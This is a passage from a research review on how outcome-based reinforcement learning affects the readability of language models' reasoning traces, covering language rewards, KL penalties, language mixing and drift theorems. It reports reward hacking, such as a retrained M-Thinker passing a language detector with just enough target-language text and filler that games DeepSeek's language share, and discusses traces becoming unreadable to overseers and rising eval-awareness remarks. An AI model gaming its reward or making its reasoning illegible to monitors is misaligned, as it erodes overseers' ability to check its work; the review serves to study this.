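DeepSeek's language reward is the share of a trace's words that are in the target language, so when the target is English, English nonsense earns the full reward. A model can also raise its score by adding English filler, without removing any foreign words. If 30 of the 100 words in a trace are Chinese, the English share is 70%. Adding 200 words of English filler raises it to 90%.

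Kirouane and Petrocheilos looked for such loopholes before training. They wrote 28 attacks on their reward, including fluent Greek filler and English text hidden inside code blocks, which the language check ignores. The draft reward gave full marks to a fluent trace that contained no computation. They fixed this by requiring at least one intermediate value that doesn't merely repeat the answer. This rules out pure filler, but a trace could still meet the requirement with an irrelevant number.

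Wang and colleagues retrained M-Thinker in their own setup, starting from Qwen3 base models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that a model had learned to exploit a loophole in the reward. The reward has two parts, which can conflict. A detector checks that the response is in the question's language, and a judge model compares the reasoning with an English solution. The resulting traces often contained Chinese and English words among poor target-language text, and a Thai example is full of broken mathematical notation. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was using its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to score well with the judge, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector.

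Stricter scoring revealed more language mixing. When Wang and colleagues counted a correct answer as consistent if at least 80% of its steps were in the target language, M-Thinker scored 38.2% on MMATH and their own method scored 37.9%, apparently with the 8-billion-parameter model. When they required 95%, M-Thinker fell to 22.9% and their method fell only to 34.3%. A study that evaluates traces with the same coarse detector it used for the reward would miss this mixing, and could report stable readability while the text got worse.

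### Whether mixing matters to a bilingual reader

Some foreign words are harmless, but language counts score them all as defects. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* includes a lemon tree problem whose solution has Korean sentences under English headings such as "Initial Investment" and "Annual Revenue". A Korean reader with a little English could follow all of it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos similarly note that Greek technical writing routinely borrows English terms, but their own target of zero switches counts those borrowings as errors.

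A complete switch of language can still leave every sentence well formed. The Llama model's English traces are useless to someone who reads only Ukrainian, but an overseer who reads only English can follow them better than the Ukrainian ones they replaced. Google DeepMind's scale would give the English traces 0 because they aren't in the language of the prompt. That score makes sense if the user is the intended reader. For a safety team that works in English, it would show a collapse in readability during the Ukrainian run, even though the traces had become easier to check.

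Traces are harder to read when they mix languages within sentences. A reader then needs to know every language in the trace, so each additional language reduces the number of people who can check it. The overall share of words in the target language is a poor measure of this kind of mixing. A trace with an English first half and a Chinese second half has the same 50% share as one that changes language every other word, though a bilingual reader would probably find the first much easier. Counting switches per sentence would distinguish them, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this by hand for about 150 traces per condition.

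None of these studies reports asking bilingual people to follow mixed traces, so the curves don't show how much readability was lost. DeepSeek does say that its language reward matches human preferences and makes the output more readable. A reader fluent in English and Chinese might lose very little from R1-Zero's occasional mixing. The broken Thai from the retrained M-Thinker would be incomprehensible even to a reader who knew all three of its languages.

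## What happens to the text when the KL penalty is weakened or removed

The KL penalty acts on every token, so it looks like a more general protection against drift than a language reward, which protects only the choice of language. Some developers include the penalty for that reason. For example, *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, lists language degradation and format drift among the problems the penalty should prevent.

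Since early 2025, however, many teams that publish their training recipes have dropped the KL penalty. None of the teams discussed here scored readability with and without the penalty, so the evidence for its effect is limited to arithmetic, incidental remarks about text quality, and experiments that measured other things.

### How hard the penalty pulls

DeepSeek estimates the KL divergence from the text the model samples. Take one token, and let $r$ be the probability the reference model gives it divided by the probability the current model gives it. The estimate for that token is

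$$r - \log r - 1$$

The estimate is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the current model is ten times as likely as the reference to write a token, $r$ is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1, or about 1.40. Multiplying by DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.0014, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. GRPO also averages the penalty over the trace. If one token in a hundred is overused this much and the rest are unchanged, the penalty for the whole trace is 0.000014.

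The penalty's effect on the model depends on how steeply the penalty rises. *iGRPO* (2026), which describes a variant of GRPO, shows that under this estimate the penalty adjusts a sampled token's probability with a weight of $\beta(r-1)$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient and $r$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. With a coefficient of 0.001, the weight is −0.0009 for a token overused tenfold and −0.0009999 for one overused ten-thousandfold. The downward push never exceeds the coefficient, however overused the token is. The outcome reward weights the same token by the advantage of the whole attempt, which is often around 1 in size. A token can therefore keep spreading if the attempts that contain it have a mean advantage above 0.001.

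Take the earlier example, in which garbled traces were right 60% of the time and clear ones 40%. Suppose a single token decides whether a trace is garbled, and the reference model picks the garbled option 1% of the time. With DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the reward and the penalty balance when about 99.8% of traces are garbled. With a coefficient of 0.1 they balance at about 75%, and with 1 at just under 2%. In this simplified case, DeepSeek's penalty does almost nothing to prevent garbling that helps the model get answers right.

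A small KL penalty may do more to limit words that spread by luck than shorthand that earns reward. Words that spread by luck have no lasting advantage, so even a weak pull towards the reference model can reverse their spread over many steps. Removing the penalty should then mostly add more of these accidental words and make little difference to the rewarded shorthand.

The same coefficient, such as 0.001, can also have quite different effects depending on the formula for the KL estimate. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), on training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to cite its evidence, reports that an alternative to DeepSeek's formula, half the square of $\log r$, stayed smoother and gave better results. With this alternative, the downward push on an overused word keeps growing, from 2.3 times the coefficient for a tenfold overuse to 9.2 times for a ten-thousandfold one. Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS*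 (2025) keeps an estimate like DeepSeek's but clips it at 10 to avoid instability. An overused word reaches that limit at about 60,000 times its reference probability. Clipping normally removes the gradient as well, so the penalty would stop pushing against the most overused words.

### A reference model that moves

R1-Zero's penalty was weaker still over the full run, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps. If a word became 10% more likely in each of the 26 400-step windows, it would end up about 12 times as likely as at the start. The KL estimate for that word would never rise above 0.0044 when measured against the latest reference model, but it would reach 1.56, about 350 times as much, when measured against the original model.

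Replacing the reference model can also make chance changes in word use permanent. Between replacements, the KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference if it starts to overuse a word by chance. If the model still overuses the word at the next replacement, the new reference includes the overuse, and the penalty then discourages a return to the earlier usage.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, so this form of the KL penalty evidently wasn't enough to keep them readable. Without a matching run that had no penalty, we can't tell whether removing it would have made them worse.

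### Recipes with no penalty

The teams that dropped the penalty gave three main reasons, and readability wasn't among them.

The first argument for removing the penalty is that it has lost its original purpose. In older training with human feedback, a learned model gave the reward, and its scores were reliable only for text similar to what it had seen. The penalty kept the trained model's output within that range. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based checker has no such range, since 77 is the correct sum whatever the surrounding prose looks like. This is a good argument about the accuracy of the reward, but it also means that the reward stays the same if the prose becomes strange.

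The second reason is that the model moves far from the reference model in any case. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for long reasoning traces. *Magistral* (Mistral, 2025) likewise says that under GRPO the model "diverges substantially regardless" and that keeping a copy of the reference model isn't worth the compute.

The third is performance. *MiMo* (2025) says that removing the penalty lets the model reach its full potential without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed it to allow less restricted updates, and reports that this caused neither instability nor over-optimization, in which a model's reward rises without a real improvement. The argument about rule-based checkers does not fully cover *Olmo 3*, because a judge model scored some of its chat tasks.

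The largest of these runs whose traces can be counted is the 32-billion-parameter run in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It took 1,200 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. But each step used 128 questions with 64 attempts at each, so the run generated about 9.8 million traces, nearly twice as many as R1-Zero.

| Recipe | Starting model | Amount of training | KL coefficient | What the developers reported about the text |
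|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 10,400 steps | 0.001, moving reference | Poor readability, some mixing of English and Chinese |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Half the steps of DeepSeek's run on the same model | 0 | Gibberish and repetition in overlong traces |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 hours on 8 A100 chips | 0 | Response length |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,200 steps | 0 | Length and reflection words |
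| *Magistral* (Medium) | Mistral Medium 3 | Several stages, with batches cut from about 8,000 to 2,000 | 0 | Mixed languages in preliminary runs, but coherent |
| *Olmo 3* (Think 7B) | Olmo 3 7B after fine-tuning and preference training | About 15 days | 0 | Response length |

Other teams kept the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL as recipes that kept it and still achieved substantial improvements. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses DeepSeek's KL coefficient of 0.001 for tasks with checkable answers. But *ENIGMA* (2025) notes that TRL, an open-source training library, turns the penalty off by default in its GRPO implementation. If a paper says only that it used GRPO, the training may therefore have included the penalty or left it out.

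### What these runs reveal about the text

The gibberish in *DAPO* appeared mainly in excessively long samples. Yu and colleagues trace it to the way standard GRPO averages over tokens. Each trace has the same total weight, so a nonsense word in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as strongly as in one of 1,000 tokens. They gave every token equal weight instead, which made the growth in length healthier. They also associate gibberish with excessively high entropy, where the model spreads its probability over too many possible next words. Both problems can also occur with the KL penalty in place. Their table of successive improvements has no row for removing the penalty, so the removal's contribution to the gibberish is unknown.

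Mistral's preliminary runs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, and a small language reward largely stopped this. R1-Zero also mixed languages, although it was trained with a KL penalty and Mistral's models weren't, so a penalty of DeepSeek's strength doesn't seem to determine whether models mix languages. The comparison is rough, though, because the base models and training data differed. Mistral also told its model to be "as casual and as long as you want" when drafting, which raised entropy and may have loosened the prose by itself.

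Hu and colleagues counted responses containing any of five reflection markers, such as "wait," and "recheck". They also read outputs from before and after step 680, when reward and length began to rise faster, and saw more pronounced reflection afterward. The count is a poor measure of readability because a trace full of nonsense could also contain "wait,". Reading the outputs could have revealed a dramatic collapse in readability, but they were looking for something else and report no ratings.

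Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained without a KL term, and their model kept reasoning in Greek. So removing the penalty doesn't by itself make a model switch language, at least in a short run with little to gain from switching.

### Experiments that varied the penalty

Hu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty and with each of two versions of it. One version adds the penalty to the training loss, as GRPO does. The other subtracts it from the reward token by token, so a longer trace can accumulate a larger total penalty, which DeepSeek suspects may hold down length. Both versions slowed training. The run without a penalty had the best average score on three benchmarks and the most growth in length. They didn't score the text of the traces.

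The survey describes a similar test in Skywork-OR1. With a KL loss, the model's measured divergence from its reference fell almost to zero, and its score on a mathematics competition levelled off. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model whose language drifted in DeepSeek's experiment without a language reward. A penalty that keeps divergence near zero would presumably have prevented most of that drift, but also much of the learning. This is an inference from a divergence figure, but it is the best available hint that a strong penalty can keep the wording from changing.

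*Quark* (2022) measured language quality at several coefficients, though on a different task, training models to avoid toxic text. As the coefficient rose, the text improved in quality and had lower perplexity, meaning that a language model could predict it more easily. Toxicity also rose slightly, which lowered the reward. When the penalty was calculated exactly, the coefficient controlled the trade-off between the two goals, but a rougher approximation made both worse. Reasoning may behave differently, because a step that is hard to predict can be the one that solves the problem.

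*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting a KL coefficient to 0.1 made training unstable and lowered overall accuracy to 27.4%. That KL term keeps two distributions within the method close to each other and doesn't involve a fixed reference model, so the result isn't relevant here.

### Whether training stays close to the start anyway

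There is a serious case that the penalty is unnecessary. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning already prefers solutions close to the starting model. They attribute this to *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from text it has just written, so each update only shifts probability among things it was already fairly likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards text it would almost never have produced.

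Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding success and applying no KL penalty. Performance on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning to the same skill level caused substantial forgetting. To find out why, they compared four training methods on the science task. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, and one that learned from outside examples of both right and wrong answers behaved like fine-tuning. This suggests that forgetting depends on whether the model wrote the text it trains on, since learning from wrong answers made little difference.

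Forgetting also correlated with the KL divergence from the starting model. Lambert quotes an $R^2$ of 0.96 for this relationship, but that figure comes from a small network that classified images of digits. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71.

The theory behind the claim applies when the reward is 0 or 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the starting model's wrong attempts and keeping the rest in their original proportions gives the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. Suppose 1% of the starting model's traces are garbled, and that, as before, 60% of garbled traces and 40% of clear ones are correct. Out of 1,000 attempts, 6 are garbled and correct and 396 are clear and correct. Garbled traces therefore make up about 1.5% of the correct ones, only slightly more than their 1% share in the starting model.

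In the selection example, by contrast, the same success rates led to almost entirely garbled text. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the model can learn. Shenfeld and colleagues' result assumes that the model can learn to be correct every time. Once it is, all advantages are zero and a garbled style stops spreading. The selection example assumes that the success rates stay at 60% and 40%, so the model can improve only by switching style. Real training falls between the two. If a model can learn to avoid errors directly, its wording may hardly change. On problems where it continues to succeed only part of the time, a style that helps a little can keep spreading.

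Long runs on hard problems are more likely to leave a model in that position. They also give small changes more time to add up, and without a penalty nothing in the objective discourages harmless but odd wording. The experiments in *RL's Razor* lasted a single pass through the data, and the researchers don't know whether their result holds at frontier scale. The experiments measured lost skills, and a model could keep all its benchmark scores while its traces became harder to follow.

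Most large runs are also only partly on-policy. DeepSeek and Yu and colleagues made 16 updates from each round of traces, so the later updates used text from a slightly older version of the model. Mistral and the Olmo 3 team updated the weights while traces were still being written. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study training of this kind. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* comes closer to their conditions because it updated the model once per round.

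Mistral, like Yu and colleagues, justifies dropping the KL penalty by saying that reasoning models move far from their starting point, while *RL's Razor* suggests that they stay near it. Both can be true, because even the closest solution to a hard problem may be far from where the model started. None of these teams separates movement towards useful habits, such as checking a result, from movement towards stranger prose.

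### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would train copies of one model on the same questions, changing only the penalty. Reasonable settings would be coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with a fixed reference model, plus 0.001 with a reference model replaced every 400 steps. The last setting reflects actual practice, since ProRL, a long open run, resets its reference model. No run would include a language reward, and all would use the same KL estimation formula and sampling temperature.

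The researchers should then compare readability at equal reward. If the run without a penalty reaches 60% accuracy at step 1,000 and the run with a penalty of 0.01 reaches it at step 2,500, they should compare those two checkpoints. At equal steps, the penalized model might look more readable simply because it had learned less. A run that levels off early, as Skywork's did, can be compared with the others only up to the accuracy it reached.

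If readability were the same for every coefficient at matched reward, the penalty would only be slowing training. If traces were more readable at higher coefficients from the start, the penalty would be protecting the text, and the results would show how much it slows training. A gap that opened only late in training would support the concern about long runs. If the run with a moving reference also ended with traces no clearer than those from the run without a penalty, gradual drift across windows would likely explain the gap.

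This experiment is feasible at small scale. The training run in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* took 216 GPU hours, so five settings with three random seeds each would take about 3,200. Fifteen runs the size of R1-Zero's would take about 1.5 million GPU hours, and the concern about long runs applies mainly at that scale. A compromise that uses less compute would be to run all five settings briefly, then continue only the runs at 0 and 0.01 for several thousand more steps.

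## Long open training runs: decline, plateau or recovery

Some open training runs have lasted several thousand steps, but in the runs below, researchers did not score the readability of the traces at regular intervals during ordinary outcome-based training. They tracked accuracy, length, repetition or the correctness of the reasoning instead, which gives only partial evidence of how readability changed.

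### Truncation and repetition in the largest runs

The largest of these runs comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Meta's study of how accuracy grows with training. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU hours, without a KL penalty. The run generated about 15 million traces, nearly three times as many as R1-Zero, if the batch size of 2,048 counts traces rather than questions. The researchers also trained Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, for 7,100 steps.

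Meta's researchers give no readability scores for their run. It would be a good place to look for drift, because they concentrated training on questions that the model got right only some of the time, where a slightly helpful style can keep becoming more common. They ignored any question on which every attempt got the same result, and permanently dropped questions once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. Accuracy on held-out questions rose smoothly towards a fitted ceiling of 64.5%.

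The reported measure closest to text quality is the truncation rate, the share of responses that hit the length limit before finishing. In several less stable recipes, truncation rose during training. Once it reached 10–15% of responses, accuracy typically fell and didn't recover without intervention. A run based on DeepSeek's recipe became unstable in this way after 6,000 GPU hours. With Meta's final recipe, truncation only occasionally approached 7% on the 8-billion-parameter model and stayed below 2% on Scout.

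Traces can contain a lot of bad text even when the truncation rate is low. In the standard setup, the training software interrupted any trace still going after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence that begins "Okay, time is up". A trace wouldn't count as truncated if the model repeated itself for thousands of tokens and then answered after the interruption, or if it wrote gibberish of ordinary length.

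Entropy also fell in all of Meta's experiments, meaning that the model became more certain of its next word. This is mildly reassuring, because *DAPO* associated gibberish with excessively high entropy, but a model could also become more certain of invented words.

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) provides more direct evidence about the text. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. Meta's researchers put ProRL at roughly 2,000 steps. That would be about 2 million traces if a step is one weight update, or at least 8 million if it is a round of four updates. NVIDIA's report also mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but 16,000 GPU hours spread over 32 GPUs would leave only nine seconds per step for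 200,000 steps.

The NVIDIA team kept a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's. They replaced the reference model when validation scores dropped or stopped improving. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the penalty against a fixed reference eventually outweighs the reward, and learning stalls after a few hundred steps. So if a fixed reference made readability plateau, accuracy would probably plateau too.

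Training had eight stages. In the third, responses suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. In the next two, the team penalized responses that didn't end properly, and length fell modestly. Length rose again in the sixth and seventh stages, this time along with validation scores.

The repetition problem improved after the team changed the reward, so this isn't a recovery under the same training. The length of training may not explain the earlier decline, because the team added the instruction-following problems at the start of the third stage. They tracked response length rather than the share of responses that repeated themselves, so the size of the problem is unclear. The team credits the KL penalty and techniques from *DAPO* with helping to keep the text coherent, but their comparison of these methods measured entropy, not coherence.

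### Better answers with worse reasoning

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) evaluated the reasoning as well as the answers in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*. They rewarded models only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice programming and commonsense questions. Every 50 iterations, they checked whether the traces were free of factual errors and included all the steps. Answers improved during training, but the traces became less likely to pass the check. Traces grew longer at first, stopped growing around the time accuracy peaked, and then shrank.

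By the end of training, the models did about as well with their reasoning switched off. Singh and colleagues suggest that the reasoning had helped the models learn but was no longer needed. If so, traces can get worse even when garbled wording has no advantage, because a wrong or missing step doesn't lower the reward once the answer stops depending on the trace. This is more likely on easy questions like these than on problems a model can't solve without written working.

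The experiment was too small to show much about long training. Each run took about 21 GPU hours and lasted 100 iterations, with 32 attempts per iteration. Each run therefore produced 3,200 traces, fewer than R1-Zero generated in seven steps. Checking every 50 iterations gives at most three points, at the start, middle and end, which is too few to distinguish decline, plateau and recovery. The paper is also inconsistent about which models the researchers trained, and doesn't explain who or what judged the reasoning.

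The check only partly measures readability. Singh and colleagues used a single verdict to cover both missing steps, which make a trace harder to follow, and factual errors, which don't. The fall may therefore be due more to errors than to missing steps.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compared different ways of fine-tuning a language model on chess before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the model to directly predict the best move led to the strongest play, but during reinforcement learning its reasoning became inconsistent with the moves it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves gave similar performance and kept the reasoning consistent. The inconsistency may have arisen because the first model had learned to choose a move without reasoning, which fits the idea that reasoning deteriorates when the answer doesn't depend on it.

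*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that monitorability doesn't always improve early in RLVR, and that the improvement depends heavily on diverse data and instruction-following tasks. A trend in the content of traces may therefore reflect the choice of training data as much as the length of training.

### Chess traces in a fixed format

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that the content of traces improved with training. They trained small models on chess puzzles and compared the traces of two, with 20 million and 50 million parameters, over about 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the model played every move of the solution correctly and 0 otherwise. They also examined how the 50-million-parameter model's choice of moves changed at steps 50, 100, 250, 500 and 750.

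The traces are written in chess notation, not natural language. Each move takes four tokens, which give the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. A trace lists several ways the game might continue, and a chess player who knows the notation can replay each one on a board.

This made it possible to measure the quality of the reasoning with Stockfish, a strong chess program. If a position has $n$ legal moves and Stockfish ranks the model's candidate in place $r$, the candidate scores

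$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

where lower is better. For example, the fourth-best of 30 moves scores about 0.10. Over training, scores improved both for the model's own moves and for the replies it predicted from its opponent. The correct move appeared in the traces more often, and the model became more likely to play the best move it had considered. It considered more alternatives but didn't look further ahead.

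The fixed format keeps the traces readable, so these results can't show whether training makes language harder to read. The model has no ordinary words whose meanings could change and no second language to switch to.

During reinforcement learning, the models began to explore moves in a less tidy order. The fine-tuning examples followed each line of play to its end before moving on to the next branch, but the models returned more often to lines they had already considered. That probably makes a trace slightly harder to follow, though returning to a promising line may also be a good way to play chess.

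Shen and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on mathematics in ordinary language, to test whether their findings about accuracy held outside chess. They trained it for up to 3,000 steps of 1,024 traces each, about 3 million traces in total, with no KL penalty. The language of the traces could have drifted in these runs, but Shen and colleagues report only accuracy.

### A run that rewarded unreadable reasoning

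*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an experiment that deliberately rewarded a model for writing reasoning that people couldn't read. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model was trained on the MATH problems for up to about 4,000 steps with 1,024 traces per step, or roughly 4 million traces and 1 billion tokens in total. The prompt told the model that its reasoning could be weird and didn't have to be understandable to humans.

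Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, judged how far each trace departed from readable mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the run with the stronger version of this judge, a response in the correct format earned

$$0.5 + u(1 + c)$$

where $u$ is the unreadability score and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with fully readable reasoning earned 0.5, while a correct answer with completely unreadable reasoning earned 2.5.

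The model learned to write unreadable text, but the text didn't help it solve problems. The sample traces from the end of the run are strings of words such as "using", "the" and "are", and look much the same whatever the problem. Accuracy rose slowly but stayed far below that of a model with readable reasoning. It was slightly higher than that of a model that answered without reasoning, and the gap didn't grow. The author attributes most of the rise to the model getting better at answering directly, along with some overfitting to the training problems.

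A model can evidently learn to write unreadable text easily when the reward favours it, but learning to write unreadable text that still supports reasoning is much harder, because training can only reinforce text that the model sometimes writes. Ordinary outcome-based training doesn't reward unreadability, so a model of this size seems unlikely to invent a useful private notation by accident in a run of similar length.

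Switching to a familiar form of writing is easier, as the small Llama model's move from Ukrainian to English showed. In a small model, drift towards another known language or clipped notes is therefore more plausible than drift towards a notation it has to invent.

The reward may also have made useful notation harder for the model to find. The author gives sample ratings of 0.66 for a solution with scrambled, shortened words and 1 for random characters. If the stronger judge gave similar ratings, a scrambled solution that was always correct would earn 1.82. Random characters followed by a guess would earn 1.5 plus the probability of guessing correctly, so they would earn more than the scrambled solution if the model guessed more than 32% of the answers correctly.

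The author warns that the model was weak, the training was small in scale and the search for good settings was incomplete. A commenter on the post predicted that a model would need to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to develop useful unreadable reasoning. The experiment also provides little evidence about milder drift, such as an odd word in an otherwise clear sentence, because such drift would have earned only a small reward for unreadability.

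### Open checkpoints for measuring readability

The table sets out how far each project gets towards a dose-response curve for readability.

| Project | Model and amount of training | What the researchers tracked | Shape it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | 8B, 7,400 steps | Accuracy every 100 steps, truncation, entropy | None, as readability wasn't part of the tests |
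| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5B, roughly 2,000 steps | Accuracy, length and entropy over eight stages | None, as repetition eased only after a change in reward |
| Singh and colleagues | Several models, 100 iterations | Correctness of reasoning every 50 iterations | Decline in correctness, from three points at most |
| Shen and colleagues | 20M and 50M, about 1,000 steps | Move quality and search order during training | Level readability, fixed by the format |
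| *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* | 1.5B, about 4,000 steps | Unreadability and accuracy during training | None for ordinary training, as the reward favoured unreadability |

Outsiders could measure the missing readability curve on models with public checkpoints. The Olmo 3 family, from the research institute Ai2, is probably the most useful. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B continues the institute's best reinforcement learning run on a much longer schedule, so its checkpoints could show whether an apparent plateau lasts.

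*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* used these checkpoints to measure how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, collapsed with preference training and rose again with RLVR. It roughly doubled between Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which differs only in having about three more weeks of RLVR. These remarks can be readable, so the increase isn't a decline in readability, but it shows that the content of traces can keep changing late in a long run. Comparing only the base and final models would have missed the fall after preference training.

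Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL-Zero Math* is a cleaner test of outcome-based training than the Think models, which were also trained on judge-scored chat tasks. It belongs to a family of models that Ai2 built for RLVR research. These models were not fine-tuned on readable traces before reinforcement learning, so any change in readability during the run would be easier to attribute to reinforcement learning.

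Shen and colleagues have released their chess models, which would suit further work on the order of reasoning but not on language drift. NVIDIA has released its final ProRL model. Comparing it with the public model it started from would show whether readability changed overall, but not when it changed.

Measuring a readability curve would cost far less than training a model. Sampling four traces for each of 200 questions at 15 checkpoints would produce 12,000 traces, about as many as R1-Zero generated in 24 training steps. A judge model could score all of them, and human readers could check a sample from each checkpoint.

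## A controlled test of reinforcement learning against supervised training

Other training on the same problems might also reduce readability, so even a clear decline during a long run wouldn't show that outcome-based reinforcement learning caused it. To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained some copies of three small models by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct answers, and others by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The study also includes three theorems about language drift, which depend heavily on its definition of drift.

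### What the definition of drift counts

Sullivan and Koller's formula, given earlier, is the expected KL divergence from human language to the model. It divides each response's probability in human language by its probability under the model, then averages the logarithm of this ratio, giving more weight to responses that are common in human language. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural.

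A model therefore has high drift if it rarely writes something that people often write, even if what it writes instead is perfectly clear. Suppose people solve a problem in two ways, both fluent, and use each half the time. If a model gives one of these traces a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.999, its drift is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.76 \text{ nats}$$

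If the probability of the neglected trace falls to 0.000001, drift rises to 6.21 nats. Drift grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, even though every trace the model writes is fluent.

The definition also penalizes gibberish only lightly. A model that writes gibberish 99% of the time and splits the other 1% evenly between the two fluent traces has a drift of only 4.61 nats. By this measure, it is closer to human language than the model that always writes fluently but almost never uses one of the two solutions.

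Reinforcement learning does narrow a model's output in this way. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on mathematics solutions in three formats, two in computer code and one in ordinary prose, then trained it with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Within one pass through the questions, the model wrote almost exclusively in one of the code formats. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture came to favour prose. If human solutions include all three formats, both models drifted from the human mixture, but a reader who doesn't know code would find the small model harder to follow after training and the large one easier.

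A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the variety. When Zhao and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the small model kept some of its prose solutions and reached about the same accuracy.

### What the theorems imply for readability

In their first theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift. They treat a training run as any series of checkpoints in which the expected reward never falls. In the proof, they blend a starting model with more and more of a model that always writes the same trace, followed by the right answer. The reward never drops below its starting level, and drift grows without limit because the probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero.

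Sullivan and Koller choose the trace that is least likely in human language, but the proof would also work with a clear one. The proof also goes directly from the starting model to the blend, whereas real training can reinforce only text that the model sometimes writes. The theorem therefore shows that the reward does not prevent drift, which is weaker than showing that training causes it. Sullivan and Koller make this distinction themselves.

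For supervised fine-tuning, the paper proves that drift has a finite upper limit. The proof assumes that each checkpoint fits the example solutions at least as well as the one before, so the model can't make any of those solutions vanishingly improbable. But the limit can be far too high to matter. Suppose a trace makes up 1% of human solutions but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the example data. The limit is then at least about 10 million nats. For comparison, a model that gave every token of a 256-token human solution a probability of 1% would have a drift of at most about 1,200 nats. The theorem also covers fine-tuning on gibberish, which would make a model's output unreadable without exceeding the limit.

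The third theorem is that any cap on drift limits reward, and some higher cap always allows a higher maximum reward. This is because a model with a perfect score never gives a wrong answer, while people sometimes do, which by this definition is infinite drift. Drift can rise even if the wording of the traces doesn't change. Suppose people get a problem right 60% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same traces but gives the right answer more often. Its drift is 1.2 nats at 99% accuracy, 2.1 at 99.9% and 3.0 at 99.99%.

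Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this kind of drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that it still counts as language drift, because a model that writes a trace leading people to the wrong answer, and then answers correctly, must be using the words in a different sense. This is reasonable for traces that contain mistakes. But a correct solution in plain English would also count as drift if people would rarely think to write it, even though a reader could follow every line.

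They also don't know how steep the trade-off is. It probably depends on the task, and they expect some tasks to need very little drift to reach an acceptable reward. They didn't test this theorem in their experiments, but they suggest it may explain why DeepSeek's language reward lowered performance. Wang and colleagues largely avoided that loss by raising the language requirement gradually.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that progress on frontier tasks will require accepting more and more language drift. That may be true of drift as they define it, but it doesn't follow that traces must become harder to read, so the evidence on readability has to come from their experiment.

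### Thirty training runs

The experiment used three base models with no fine-tuning: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. Because these models are weak, GSM8K, an easy dataset, could stand in for a difficult new task. GSM8K also includes the written solutions that supervised fine-tuning needs. Sullivan and Koller searched for the best settings for each model and method, then trained each combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

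For reinforcement learning, they used DAPO, the variant of GRPO described earlier, with a limit of 256 tokens per response. They tried 64 or 128 attempts per question and one or two passes through the data. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so a full run would generate roughly 0.5 to 1.9 million traces, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

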